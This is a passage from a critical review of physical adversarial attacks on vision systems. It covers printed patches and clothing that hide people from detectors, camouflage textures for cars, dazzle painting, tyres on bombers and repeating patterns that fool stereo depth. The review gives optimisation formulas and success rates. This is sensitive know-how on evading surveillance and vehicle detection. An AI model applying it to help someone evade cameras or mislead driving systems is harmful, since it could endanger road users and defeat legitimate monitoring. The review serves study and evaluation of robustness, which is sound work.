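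When Thys and colleagues minimised the product of objectness and class probability, one of their patterns ended up looking like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. They expected such a pattern to transfer poorly to detectors not trained on that class.

They pasted each version into test photographs and counted how many of the people YOLOv2 had originally found were still detected. YOLOv2 still found 87.1% of them with a square of random noise, 77.6% with the pattern that lowered only the class probability, 39.3% with the combined version, and 26.5% with the version that lowered only the objectness. The noise square provides a baseline, because covering part of a person already causes some misses.

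There is much less evidence for the printed board. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding it and reported that it seemed to work quite well, but gave no success rate. The holder had to keep it in the right position, because the optimisation had always placed the pattern at the centre of the body. The pattern also did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

### What cloth adds

A board stays flat, but a shirt folds and stretches as its wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, included these deformations in the optimisation. They filmed people in a shirt with a printed checkerboard and recorded how the corners of the squares moved between frames. To these control points they fitted a thin plate spline, a formula for how far every other point on the cloth moves. For a point p at horizontal position φ and vertical position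 ψ, the shift in either direction is

$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1\varphi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U(\lVert \hat{p}_i - p \rVert), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

The *a* terms move, stretch or slant the whole pattern evenly. The sum bends it, with each control point p̂_i contributing according to its distance from p.

The researchers then printed the pattern on a T-shirt and filmed its wearer walking beside people in ordinary clothes. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and found the others, which excluded frames where the detector had simply failed. For comparison, they made one shirt with a pattern designed without simulating folds, and another with a pattern from Thys and colleagues' published code. The table gives the share of successful frames when software inserted the pattern into a video and when a person wore the shirt.

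| Pattern on the shirt | Detector | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 24% | 18% |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, without folds | YOLOv2 | 48% | 37% |
| Xu and colleagues, without folds | Faster R-CNN | 34% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with folds | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
| Xu and colleagues, with folds | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% |

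Simulating folds raised the physical success rate by about 20 percentage points for both detectors. But in five of the six rows, the physical rate is about three quarters of the digital rate whether or not the optimisation included folds, so something other than folding must cause most of the loss between digital and physical results.

The 57% also depends on favourable conditions. The detection threshold was fairly high, at 0.7. The shirt worked well up to 4 m from the camera and 20 degrees to the side. Its success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 m the camera could not resolve the pattern clearly. The rate fell to 32% when the wearer sat down, because sitting hid part of the shirt. A busy background mattered less, since the shirt still worked in 54% of frames at a crossroads with traffic and crowds.

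Movement seems to make hiding harder, even with a pattern designed for clothing. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), which modelled wrinkles and the curve of the body, reports success rates against YOLOv2 of 86.56% in digital tests and, in physical tests, up to 100% for a person standing still and 77% for a moving one. The 100% is the best case, so it doesn't show that printing made the pattern work better.

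### Many detectors at once

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, studied how well one pattern works against several detectors. Thys and colleagues lowered only the highest objectness at each step, whereas Wu and colleagues pushed down the scores of all the candidate boxes together:

$$L_{\text{obj}}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I} \sum_i \max\{S_i(R_\theta(I, P)) + 1,\; 0\}^2$$

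R_θ(I, P) is the photograph I with the pattern P on each person, after a random change θ in lighting or angle. S_i is the raw score of candidate i, which is positive if the detector predicts an object there. A candidate scoring below −1 adds nothing to the sum, so boxes that the detector would reject anyway don't affect the optimisation. To attack several detectors, the researchers add up the same expression for each.

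They report average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct, across all thresholds. A lower figure means a stronger attack. Their YOLOv2 pattern lowered YOLOv2's average precision from 63.6% to 10.7%. It also lowered that of one version of Faster R-CNN, which they had not attacked directly, from 82.2% to 21.5%. But a plain grey rectangle of the same size lowered the Faster R-CNN figure to 50.0%, so covering the torso accounts for more than half of the pattern's apparent transfer to that detector.

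How well a pattern transferred also depended on the detector it was computed against. The YOLOv2 pattern reduced YOLOv3's score from 81.6% to 18.1%, while a pattern computed against Faster R-CNN reduced it only to 40.2%. Patterns computed against two or three detectors at once were generally less effective than the YOLOv2 pattern in this test, but they were the most effective on other collections of photographs.

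Attacking several detectors at once involves a compromise, because a change that lowers one detector's scores may raise another's. Xu and colleagues tried two ways of balancing YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. Minimising the average of the two errors gave digital success rates of 60% against YOLOv2 and 32% against Faster R-CNN. Giving more weight, at each step, to whichever detector the pattern was fooling least gave 53% and 47%. Patterns made for a single detector did better against that detector, with 74% for YOLOv2 and 61% for Faster R-CNN, but achieved only 10 to 13% against the other one.

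Wu and colleagues printed their patterns on sweatshirts and photographed a wearer from the front and back at ten locations. Shirts designed to fool YOLOv2 hid the wearer from it in about half of the photographs, but did not work well against other detectors. FCOS, a detector of a different design, was the easiest to fool with printed posters but was hard to fool with the shirts. They suggest this is because the shirts looked more like the clothing in FCOS's training photographs.

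### Where the digital success goes

To find out why printed patterns lose strength, Wu and colleagues photographed "paper dolls", which were printed photographs of people with small printed patterns laid on them. The dolls had no folds and no moving wearer, so if cloth caused the loss, they should have given nearly the same results as the digital tests. The dolls did only slightly better than full-size posters. Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the loss came from the camera's processing, the limited number of pixels and image compression.

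This fits the constant gap in Xu and colleagues' results, but the two teams disagree about whether simulating folds helps. Wu and colleagues also tried thin plate splines and found they made the patterns worse, probably because the extra variation made the optimisation harder. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues used deformations measured on a real shirt, while Wu and colleagues simulated random crumpling, which may have forced the pattern to work on shapes that a shirt rarely takes.

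Wu and colleagues also held one of the posters upside down, and it performed poorly. The colours and shapes were the same, so the detector must have been responding to the specific pattern, not just to a busy, colourful surface.

### Patterns that work from every side

A pattern on the chest leaves the camera's view when its wearer turns. From an angle, the camera captures only a strip of the pattern, and that strip was not optimised to work by itself. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) call this the segment-missing problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*.

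Covering the whole garment with copies of the patch seems an obvious solution, but the camera then usually captures pieces of several copies. Hu and colleagues tested this by cutting random squares from such a tiling and pasting them onto people in photographs. The original patch of Thys and colleagues, pasted whole, reduced YOLOv2's average precision from 100% to 35.2%. The random squares reduced it only to 82.7%, so most of the effect was gone. (The starting value is 100% by definition, because Hu and colleagues used YOLOv2's own results on the unaltered photographs as the correct answers.)

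They therefore made a texture in which any piece of sufficient size works. The method treats the pattern as a square tile whose right edge continues at the left edge and whose bottom edge continues at the top, as on the surface of a ring doughnut, or torus. If the tile z has side L, a piece that starts at position (i, j) has the values

$$\text{crop}(u, v) = z\big[(i + u) \bmod L,\; (j + v) \bmod L\big]$$

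where "mod L" means that a position beyond the edge starts again from the other side. At each step of the optimisation, the software picks a random starting position, cuts out a piece, places it on people in photographs and changes the tile to lower the detector's scores. Many of the pieces run across the joins, so the finished tile repeats without visible or ineffective seams. Repetition can also confuse stereo matching, but here its purpose is to cover a garment of any size.

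Hu and colleagues first train a generator, a network that turns a grid of random numbers into a texture. It applies the same operations at every position, so a larger grid produces a larger texture with similar properties throughout. They then keep the generator fixed and use the wrapped-around crops to optimise a small tile of input numbers, rather than optimising the texture's pixels directly.

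Random squares from the finished texture reduced YOLOv2's average precision to 36.2%, almost as low as with the whole original patch and much lower than the 82.7% with the tiled patch. Much of this gain comes from the generator. With random numbers and no search for the best tile, it lowered precision to 47.0%, while wrapped-around cropping applied directly to pixels lowered it only to 66.4%. Ordinary random crops from a larger patch did slightly better than wrapped-around cropping alone, at 60.6%, but such a patch has a fixed size and can't cover a whole garment. Wrapping mainly allows the texture to be extended, and it works best with the generator.

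Three people wearing clothes made from the printed fabric turned slowly 2 m from a camera, indoors and outdoors. Hu and colleagues averaged the success rate over nine detection thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so the result doesn't depend on one favourable threshold. Success against YOLOv2 evidently depended heavily on how much fabric was visible, with rates of 89.3% for a dress, 77.1% for a T-shirt and 28.7% for a skirt. Clothes with a random colour pattern succeeded in 9.2% of cases.

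From the front and back, the texture hid the wearer almost every time. It worked less well from the side, where a body is narrower and the camera captures less fabric. The older patches, when tiled over a garment, hid the wearer less than half the time at almost every angle. Clothes designed to fool Faster R-CNN did so in 93.0% of cases, a higher rate than the YOLOv2 clothes achieved against YOLOv2, although Xu and colleagues had found Faster R-CNN harder to fool. A detector's resistance to one kind of pattern therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another.

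Hu and colleagues had decided against computing the pattern on a three-dimensional model of a dressed person because software struggled to reproduce how clothes naturally deform. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used such a model in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. They rendered a digital person from many angles and shifted the texture randomly at each step, so that the pattern did not need exact placement on the body. The resulting shirt and trousers hid two people from an undefended Faster R-CNN in 96.06% of frames as they turned in circles, and still worked in most frames against nine defences. This result used a single threshold of 0.5, so it isn't directly comparable with Hu and colleagues' average over nine thresholds.

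### Patterns that survive distance

As a person moves away from the camera, each pixel covers a larger area of the pattern and averages its colours. Fine detail blends into an even tone, like the dots in a newspaper photograph. The smoothness term in Thys and colleagues' method reduces this problem, but the gradual colour changes it allows also lose contrast when averaged.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, divided the pattern into small areas of uniform colour, called superpixels. Averaging identical pixels does not change their colour, so a uniform area keeps its colour until it appears smaller than about one camera pixel. The optimisation adjusts both the colours and the boundaries of these areas. Dividing a finished pattern into superpixels did not make it stronger.

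Bagley and colleagues displayed the patterns on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, because printing a new pattern for every test is slow and people never stand in exactly the same way twice. They tested at distances from 2 to 9 m and from various angles. At most distances, the superpixel patterns lowered the detector's scores more than Thys and colleagues' patch did. The effect of all the patterns varied erratically and tended to fade with distance. The detector's scores for figures without any pattern also fell with distance, so a low score at 9 m is not entirely due to the pattern.

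The screen makes the comparison fair, but it isn't fully realistic because it emits light and stays flat. In tests with real people who moved and turned, both kinds of pattern had only partial success, failing in most of the positions the researchers tried. Superpixel patches work better than an older patch, but they aren't reliable at the distances of a typical street camera.

### Unfamiliar detectors and transformers

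Bagley and colleagues also pasted their YOLOv2 patterns into photographs and ran other detectors on the altered photographs. One was DETR, which uses a transformer, a type of network that can relate any part of the image directly to any other. The table gives the average precision that remained, counting each detector's results on unaltered photographs as 100%. The YOLOv5 models run from n, the smallest, to x, the largest.

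| Detector | Random noise | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Superpixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (white-box) | 92% | 25% | 22% |
| YOLOv5n | 92% | 35% | 27% |
| YOLOv5s | 94% | 33% | 38% |
| YOLOv5m | 97% | 74% | 62% |
| YOLOv5l | 86% | 75% | 68% |
| YOLOv5x | 88% | 81% | 78% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| DETR | 78% | 51% | 49% |

DETR kept more of its average precision than the two smallest YOLOv5 models, but less than Faster R-CNN and the three larger YOLOv5 models. With the superpixel patch, DETR's average precision was 29 percentage points lower than with random noise, compared with 26 points lower for Faster R-CNN and 10 for the largest YOLOv5. Noise alone also affected DETR more than any other model. The patterns affected the larger YOLOv5 models much less than the smaller ones, so size seems to have mattered more here than whether the detector used a transformer.

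This was a digital test of only one transformer, using patterns computed against a different model, so it doesn't show how a newer transformer would perform against a pattern made specifically for it. None of these experiments tested open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever a text describes instead of a fixed list of classes. Such a detector might still find "someone in a patterned shirt" even if the pattern lowers its score for "person".

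Bagley and colleagues repeated the transfer tests in the physical world, but wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". A reader who saw only the table of digital results would expect the patterns to work reasonably well against the smaller YOLOv5 models.

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) claim stronger transfer for TriPatch, which they introduced in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. TriPatch attacks three stages of detection. One term in its loss lowers the confidence of boxes that contain people, another pushes the boxes away from the person's true position, and a third targets the step in which a detector discards overlapping boxes. The purpose of the third term is unclear, because it penalises overlap between boxes, and boxes that overlap less are more likely to survive that step. The researchers nevertheless report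 that removing any of the three terms weakened the attack.

In digital tests with eight detectors on a standard pedestrian dataset, average precision fell below 45% for every combination of the detector used to make the pattern and the detector attacked. The paper's text and main table conflict over which detector made the pattern and which was attacked, so the figures for individual pairs are unreliable. If the text is right, Faster R-CNN was the most resistant target, keeping an average precision of 28 to 44%. If the table's labels are right, a pattern made for YOLOv2 reduced average precision to about 1% or less on all eight detectors. That would be extraordinary, because the pattern would have worked better on most of the other detectors than on YOLOv2 itself.

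TriPatch's physical tests took place at 0.5 to 1.5 m and at most 30 degrees to the side. Yan and colleagues describe 1.5 m as typical of far-range surveillance, but it is closer to the distance of a door intercom. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt had already worked at 4 m. TriPatch may well improve digital transfer, but its results provide little evidence that it would hide a pedestrian on a street.

### Other cameras and thermal images

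If much of the loss happens during imaging, as the paper dolls suggest, a pattern that works with one camera may fail with another that sharpens, compresses or balances colours differently. Xu and colleagues shot all their videos on a phone, so their 57% doesn't show how much results vary between cameras.

Some patterns are designed to work across different cameras. Yan and colleagues included one in a digital comparison, where it was stronger than Thys and colleagues' patch against seven of eight detectors. But a digital test involves no camera, so it can't measure whether the pattern works across cameras. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in their survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, that success with one camera at one distance is not enough to support strong claims about real use.

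Many surveillance systems also use thermal cameras at night. These detect the heat that objects emit, unlike the cameras that Wang and colleagues misled with infrared lamps. Two inks at the same temperature can look almost identical in a thermal image, so a printed shirt may show no pattern while its wearer's warm body stands out.

Researchers have attacked thermal detectors with materials that change how warm parts of the body appear. Hiding from both thermal and visible-light cameras is harder because a single garment has to produce effective patterns of both heat and colour. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe patches that do this, and more recent clothing that looks harmless until the wearer activates it with heat. Their survey is qualitative and does not compare success rates, so it is better evidence that such attacks are possible than of how often they would work. It also suggests that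 a disagreement between the two cameras could serve as a warning.

### From single frames to tracked people

All the success rates above are calculated from single frames or photographs, even where the researchers filmed a moving person. A surveillance system usually adds a tracker, which also assigns each person an identity. An attack that succeeds in 57% of frames leaves the person visible in the other 43%, and the tracker may need only a few of those to follow the person.

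As an illustration, suppose a tracker starts to follow someone after three consecutive detections. If each frame independently had a 43% chance of a detection, the expected wait would be

$$\frac{1 - p^3}{(1 - p)\,p^3} = \frac{1 - 0.43^3}{0.57 \times 0.43^3} \approx 20 \text{ frames}$$

which is about two thirds of a second at 30 frames per second. At a success rate of 96%, p is 0.04 and the wait rises to about 16,000 frames, or roughly nine minutes. A moderately successful shirt would therefore barely delay the tracker, while a very successful one could hide its wearer for the whole time it takes to walk past.

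Frames are not independent. A person may stay hidden for several seconds while facing the camera, then become visible when they turn sideways, as happened with Hu and colleagues' texture. The order of the failures therefore matters as much as their number, but a single percentage doesn't show it.

An attack can also disrupt a tracker without hiding anyone completely. If detections stop and start again, the system may treat the same person as two people, or confuse one person with another. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe attacks that aim to cause these errors, and recommend measuring whether a system identifies each person consistently over time. The consequences depend on the system's purpose. A system that sounds an alarm whenever it detects anyone in a closed building only has to detect a person in one frame, while one that counts visitors or follows a suspect between rooms can fail even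 if it detects the person most of the time.

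## Painted and wrapped vehicles

A pattern on a vehicle should be easier to simulate than one on clothing, because a vehicle does not fold. But the pattern still has to work on a curved surface that a camera may view from any side and in different light. Naval painters faced similar difficulties a century ago, when they designed patterns to mislead people.

### What dazzle painting did to people

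Camouflage can make an object blend into its background, break up its outline so that observers can't tell what it is, or mislead them about its speed or heading. Blending in failed for ships in the First World War because no paint matches the sea and sky in every light and weather. Britain and the United States instead used dazzle painting, which covered ships in high-contrast patterns. It is unrelated to dazzling by light. About 4,000 merchant ships and more than 400 warships were painted this way.

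Dazzle painting was meant to make a ship harder to hit with a torpedo, though the ship remained visible. A German torpedo travelled at about 65 km/h and took nearly a minute to cover 1 km, so the submariner had to aim at the point the ship would reach by then. Breaking up the ship's outline could hide its class, and therefore its likely speed. The pattern probably had little effect on how fast the ship appeared to move. Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024) calculated in *Dazzle camouflage* that a 100 m ship at top speed, 1 km away, crosses the view at only 0.7 degrees per second, whereas an experiment in which patterns did distort perceived speed used 20 degrees per second.

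Some designs used forced perspective to mislead observers about a ship's heading. The painted shapes got smaller towards the bow, as they would appear to on a receding surface, so the bow seemed to point further away from the observer than it did.

In 1919 Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested 12 designs on model ships. Six observers viewed the models through a periscope and set a dial to the heading they perceived. Blodgett reported errors of up to about 60 degrees for the painted ships and almost none for plain grey or black ones.

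Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*, found that the paint accounted for only a small part of these errors. Blodgett had averaged the size of the errors without regard to their direction, and some of his arithmetic was wrong. He also didn't record who had viewed the plain ships, or how often. Meese and Strong excluded 40 of the 288 recorded results and separated two effects in the rest. Horizon bias makes any distant ship seem closer to side-on than it is. Forced perspective should cause a twist, which makes the bow seem to turn away from the observer.

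The two effects add up when a ship is approaching at an angle and oppose each other when it is heading away. If the average error is λ for approaching ships and ρ for receding ones, the horizon bias h and the twist w are

$$h = \frac{\lambda + \rho}{2}, \qquad w = \frac{\lambda - \rho}{2}$$

The averages were 31.4 and 18.0 degrees, which gives a horizon bias of 24.7 degrees and a twist of 6.7 degrees. When one design that lacked a clear perspective pattern is excluded, the twist is 7.2 degrees.

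Even 7 degrees may overstate how much the paint contributed, because a plain ship can also look slightly twisted. In a control experiment, Meese and Strong showed 16 people photographs of Blodgett's ships, as painted and with the pattern edited to grey. The horizon bias was 19.4 degrees in both cases, and the paint changed the twist by only 3.1 degrees. The photographs showed the ships from a slightly higher viewpoint than the periscope, which may have weakened the effect. Lovell and colleagues used a computer model of a liner and measured a twist of 3.6 degrees for plain grey and almost 10 for their strongest pattern, so the pattern added about 6 degrees.

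This error might not have saved the ship. When Lovell and colleagues simulated torpedo attacks, the patterned ships had little or no advantage over grey ones. The patterns reduced the horizon bias, which had been protecting the ships, and the twist cancelled part of the remaining bias when a ship was heading away. The researchers thought that dazzle painting might still have helped fast ships against experienced submariners, who probably had less horizon bias. Wartime records don't settle the question. American authorities reported that only 1% of their painted ships had sunk, but didn't compare them with unpainted ones.

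### Computing a texture for a whole car

Dazzle painting was meant to mislead an observer who had already found the ship. Adversarial camouflage, a computed texture that covers a three-dimensional object, is usually meant to stop a detector from finding the object.

To compute such a texture, the software must calculate how recolouring part of the car, such as a door, would alter the camera image and then the detector's confidence score. For a flat patch, rotating and scaling the pattern gives a reasonable approximation of how it will look to the camera, but a car body also bends the texture, hides part of it from each viewpoint and shades the rest. The calculation therefore needs a renderer, software that turns a three-dimensional model into a picture.

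An ordinary driving simulator can render a painted car, but an optimiser can't use it to calculate which change to the paint would lower the detector's score. CAMOU (2019) solved this by training a neural network to imitate the rendering, because the calculation is possible with a neural network. The texture could then exploit errors in the imitation as well as weaknesses in the detector. Another early method used a genetic algorithm, which tries many textures and recombines the best ones.

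Differentiable renderers removed the need for an imitation. In ordinary rendering, a pixel at the edge of a car belongs either to the car or to the road, so a tiny movement of the edge changes nothing or makes the colour jump. A differentiable renderer blends the two gradually, so the optimiser can trace a change in the detector's score back to a point on the car. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, describe how later methods each addressed a further weakness:

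- FCA (2022) covered the whole vehicle, because a partly painted car is easier to detect when something hides the painted area or the car is far away.
- DTA (2022) added a photo-realistic renderer, because the earlier pictures looked too little like real ones.
- ACTIVE (2023) projected the texture onto the car from three directions, so that the same pattern could fit vehicles of different shapes.
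- RAUCA (2024) simulated different weather and light. A later version, RAUCA-E2E (2025), also reduced the errors that arise when software transfers the texture to the car's surface.

Most of these methods still relied on scenes from a driving simulator, usually CARLA. Simulated paint and light differ from real paint and light, and a texture may depend on details that exist only in the simulator.

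### A car model that can be relit

R-PGA instead builds its model of the car from photographs, using Gaussian splatting. This technique represents an object as many small, soft-edged ellipsoids and adjusts them until their rendered image matches the photographs from every side. The model is realistic and quick to render, but the standard version stores colour and lighting together, so a point on the bonnet can have a different colour from each viewpoint. PGA, an earlier method from the same researchers, optimised a texture on this kind of model. The texture could develop a different pattern for each viewpoint, which no printer can reproduce on one car.

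R-PGA separates the paint from the light. Each ellipsoid has its own surface colour, roughness, metallic shine and orientation, and the light that leaves it towards the camera is

$$L_o(\omega_o) = \int_{\Omega} f_r(\omega_i, \omega_o)\, L_i(\omega_i)\,(\omega_i \cdot n)\; d\omega_i$$

L_i is the light arriving from direction ω_i, and f_r is the share of it that the surface reflects towards the camera, in direction ω_o. The vector n points straight out of the surface, and the last factor reduces the contribution of light that strikes at a shallow angle. The integral adds up the reflected light from all incoming directions. The software can change L_i to simulate dusk or harsh sun, while the optimiser changes only the surface colour, which is part of f_r. A second network repaints the background to match the new light.

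The other change concerns expectation over transformation. A good average over many views can hide a bad angle, and Lou and colleagues found that three earlier methods failed at similar angles. R-PGA therefore keeps a difficulty score s_i for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and picks combination i with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The score is a running average of how confidently the detector found the car in that combination. All scores start at 10, so the optimiser soon tries every combination, and it later returns more often to those where the detector still finds the car confidently.

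The sampling only mildly favours harder combinations. If the scores settle near the confidence for a single picture, they lie between 0 and 1. With τ = 1, as in the experiments, the hardest combination then comes up at most 2.7 times as often as the easiest. Lou and colleagues prove that the sampling minimises an upper limit on the worst case. With 100 combinations, however, this limit can exceed the true worst case by 4.6, when the worst possible score is 1, so the proof guarantees little about the worst angle.

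An ablation test, which removes one part of a method at a time, also suggests that relighting mattered more than the preference for difficult views. The detectors' average precision was 6.8% with the full method, 9.7% without that preference and 12.6% without the relightable model.

### R-PGA in simulation and on a model car

The researchers optimised the texture against YOLOv3, then tested it on YOLOv3 and five detectors not used in the optimisation: YOLOX, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and two based on transformers, Deformable DETR and PVT. The simulated tests covered six weather and lighting conditions, including darkness and fog, and distances of 5 to 20 m. The camera circled the car at ten heights, from level with it to directly overhead, and took 4,320 pictures of each camouflage.

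For the physical test, the patterns were printed as stickers and put on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5, not a full-size car. Each camouflage was photographed about 1,200 times in strong, normal and low light, and YOLOv3 was the only detector used.

The table gives the average precision that remained. GCAC and GRAC are two other methods from 2025. GCAC balances the influence of different views, and GRAC models how light interacts with the surface.

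| Camouflage | Simulation, six detectors | Model car, all lighting | Model car, low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 91% | 92% |
| DTA | 36% | 83% | 91% |
| ACTIVE | 26% | 33% | 40% |
| GRAC | 24% | 63% | 82% |
| GCAC | 19% | 56% | 82% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 14% | 35% | 45% |
| R-PGA | 7% | 28% | 36% |

The simulation column shows averages recalculated from the paper's scores for individual detectors, because some of the paper's own averages don't match those scores. Two of the paper's tables also list the same YOLOv3 scores under different older methods, so the order of those methods in simulation is uncertain.

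R-PGA did best in both tests, but on the model car it led ACTIVE, its strongest rival, by only 4 percentage points. Lou and colleagues report a 6-point lead, which is over RAUCA-E2E. For the older methods, success in simulation was a poor guide to success on the model car. GCAC did better than ACTIVE in simulation but much worse on the model car. Low light nearly cancelled the effect of GCAC and GRAC, although GRAC was designed to cope with changes in light.

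The camera positions limit how far the test's results apply to traffic. The camera pointed down at the model at 30 or 60 degrees, closer to the view from a drone or a tall pole than from another car. It was 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to 4.8 to 12 m at full size, but a driver-assistance system must detect a stationary car from much further away. In the simulation, too, only one of the ten camera heights was level with the car.

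Newer detectors also resisted the camouflage better. Lou and colleagues tested DINO, a strong transformer-based detector, and GLIP, which finds objects from a written description. R-PGA reduced average precision from 90% to 74% for DINO and from 94% to 67% for GLIP. The best older camouflage did almost as well, lowering the figures to 77% and 69%. Both detectors evidently still found the simulated car in most pictures, so the claim that R-PGA compromises even the most advanced systems is too strong.

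### One texture against several detectors

Computing the texture against several detectors at once could improve transfer, provided that the detectors don't all have the same weaknesses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, therefore compared detectors by their gradients, which show how each one's score responds to changes in the texture. For two detectors with gradients g_a and g_b, the similarity is

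$$S = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

The similarity between two detectors is 1 if the same changes would fool both and −1 if a change that fools one would help the other. The researchers started with the least similar pair, then added detectors one at a time, each time choosing the one least like those already chosen. They ended with YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet, the last two of which use transformers. A fifth detector added almost nothing. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN made a poor pair because they are very similar.

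Simply adding up the gradients of dissimilar detectors can produce a texture change that hides the car from one detector but exposes it to another. Suppose that two colour values in the texture lower detector A's score fastest when they change in the direction (3, 0), and detector B's when they change in the direction (−0.8, 0.6). The sum is (2.2, 0.6). Its dot product with B's direction is −1.4, so this change would make the car easier for B to detect.

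The framework first makes the two directions perpendicular and equal in length, while keeping them as close as possible to the originals. In this example, the sum of the new directions points along (0.76, 1.19), and a step that way lowers both scores. The framework does this separately for each small square of the texture, because the directions for two detectors may conflict on the doors and agree on the roof. It also gives more weight to the detector that is hardest to fool.

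Besides being smooth, the texture is designed to lower the confidence of every box that overlaps the car, whatever its class. It is also designed to flatten the detectors' internal response to the car, since different networks often respond to similar features. Without this flattening, the success rate against unfamiliar detectors fell by 13 to 15 percentage points.

The simulated tests used 20 locations not used in the optimisation, at noon and at dawn or dusk, in sunny and overcast weather. The camera viewed the car from all sides, at distances of 5 to 40 m and downward angles of 0 to 50 degrees. An attack counted as successful if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 0.5. The physical test used a 1:18 model car covered in printed film. The angles, distances and conditions varied, but the paper doesn't specify them. Liu and colleagues did not test a full-size car either.

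| Detectors | Success in simulation | Success on the model car |
|---|---|---|
| The four used to compute the texture | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Other convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Other transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% |

The texture worked slightly better against other detectors than against the four used to compute it. This is unusual and probably means the four were harder to fool. A simpler texture, computed against only Swin-T and YOLOv3, gave a similar result. It lowered average precision from 94% to 41% for Swin-T, and from 90% to 22% for Cascade R-CNN, which was not used to compute it.

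Success also varied with the camera angle, which the overall figures don't show. It was highest from the front, the rear and above. Most earlier methods did much worse when the camera was level with the car and facing its side, as it would be when a car crosses a junction. The new texture was also less effective from this angle, but its drop was smaller. These success rates aren't comparable with R-PGA's average precision, and neither paper tested the other's textures.

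Liu and colleagues also computed a texture against both Swin-T and DPT, a network that estimates distance from a single image. In simulation, the error in DPT's estimates was 56.7 with this texture and 7.9 with one that targeted only detectors, in units that the paper doesn't state. The new texture was slightly less effective at hiding the car than the detector-only one. This was a white-box attack on DPT, so it doesn't show that a car's own distance estimates would fail. Textures that falsify stereo depth instead cause false matches between two images.

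A scale model tests whether a printed texture still works through a real lens and in real light, which a simulation can't. It leaves out road conditions such as dirt, reflections in full-size windows and the blur of a passing car. Full-size tests would also have to include a car's own software, since the published sign attacks mostly failed against production cars.

### Tyres on bombers

Military forces have tried much simpler patterns in the field. In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings and bodies of Russian Tu-95 bombers. That September, a NATO military official said the tyres were probably there to protect the aircraft against drones, but that NATO did not know whether they would have any effect.

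A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave another explanation. She said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above when there are tyres on its wings.

Some missiles find their target by comparing the view from their camera with a stored image. Tyres laid on an aircraft could weaken the match by adding dark rings and interrupting the straight edges of the wings, much as disruptive camouflage breaks up an outline for people. This requires no access to the missile's software. The missile's operators could respond by adding pictures of aircraft with tyres to the stored images or training data, so any benefit might be temporary.

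Moore's remarks support the idea that tyres can confuse image recognition, but they included no measured success rate and did not establish that tyres had caused a missile to miss. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit bombers at several Russian air bases, and footage showed tyres on some of the aircraft. Ukraine's president said each of the 117 drones had its own operator. The tyres did not prevent those hits, but an operator watching video can recognise a bomber with tyres on it, so the attack is weak evidence about their effect on automatic image matching.

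## Repeating patterns and other causes of false depth

A camera system can recognise an object correctly and still put it at the wrong distance. For a stereo camera, the simplest cause is a pattern that repeats from left to right.

### Why a fence can have several distances

For a point x in the left image, a stereo system gives each candidate disparity d a matching cost C(x, d), which is low if the two places look alike, and keeps the candidate with the lowest cost. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, then, as Xing, Cao and colleagues write in *DepthVanish* (2025),

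$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$$

for every whole number n, positive or negative. The true match is the one with n = 0, but the costs at d + s and d − s are nearly the same, so a little noise or an uneven reflection can decide which one the system picks.

For the example camera, depth in metres is 388.8 divided by disparity in pixels, so an object at 7 m has a disparity of 55.5 pixels. If the object has a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels, the nearest false matches are at 75.5 and 35.5 pixels, which correspond to 5.1 m and 10.9 m. A match two repeats away, at 15.5 pixels, would put the object at 25 m. The errors are larger on the far side because depth is inversely proportional to disparity.

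The false distances also depend on the size of the real pattern. If the bars of a fence are p metres apart, they repeat every fp/Z pixels in the image. Putting this into the stereo formula gives

$$Z_n = \frac{Z\,B}{B + np}$$

where Z is the true distance, B the baseline and Z_n the distance at a match n repeats away. In the example, 20 pixels at 7 m corresponds to bars about 19 cm apart. Since the focal length has dropped out, the ratio of false to true distance stays the same as the car approaches, and the far match is always 1.56 times too far away. A system that knows its own speed could in principle notice this, because a stationary fence would seem to approach 1.56 times as fast as the car is moving.

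If the bars are further apart than the two lenses, B − p is negative and the first false match on the far side does not exist. A camera with a 7 cm baseline could therefore misplace this fence only by placing it too close, at 1.9 m instead of 7 m.

### Ghost obstacles from louvres and grilles

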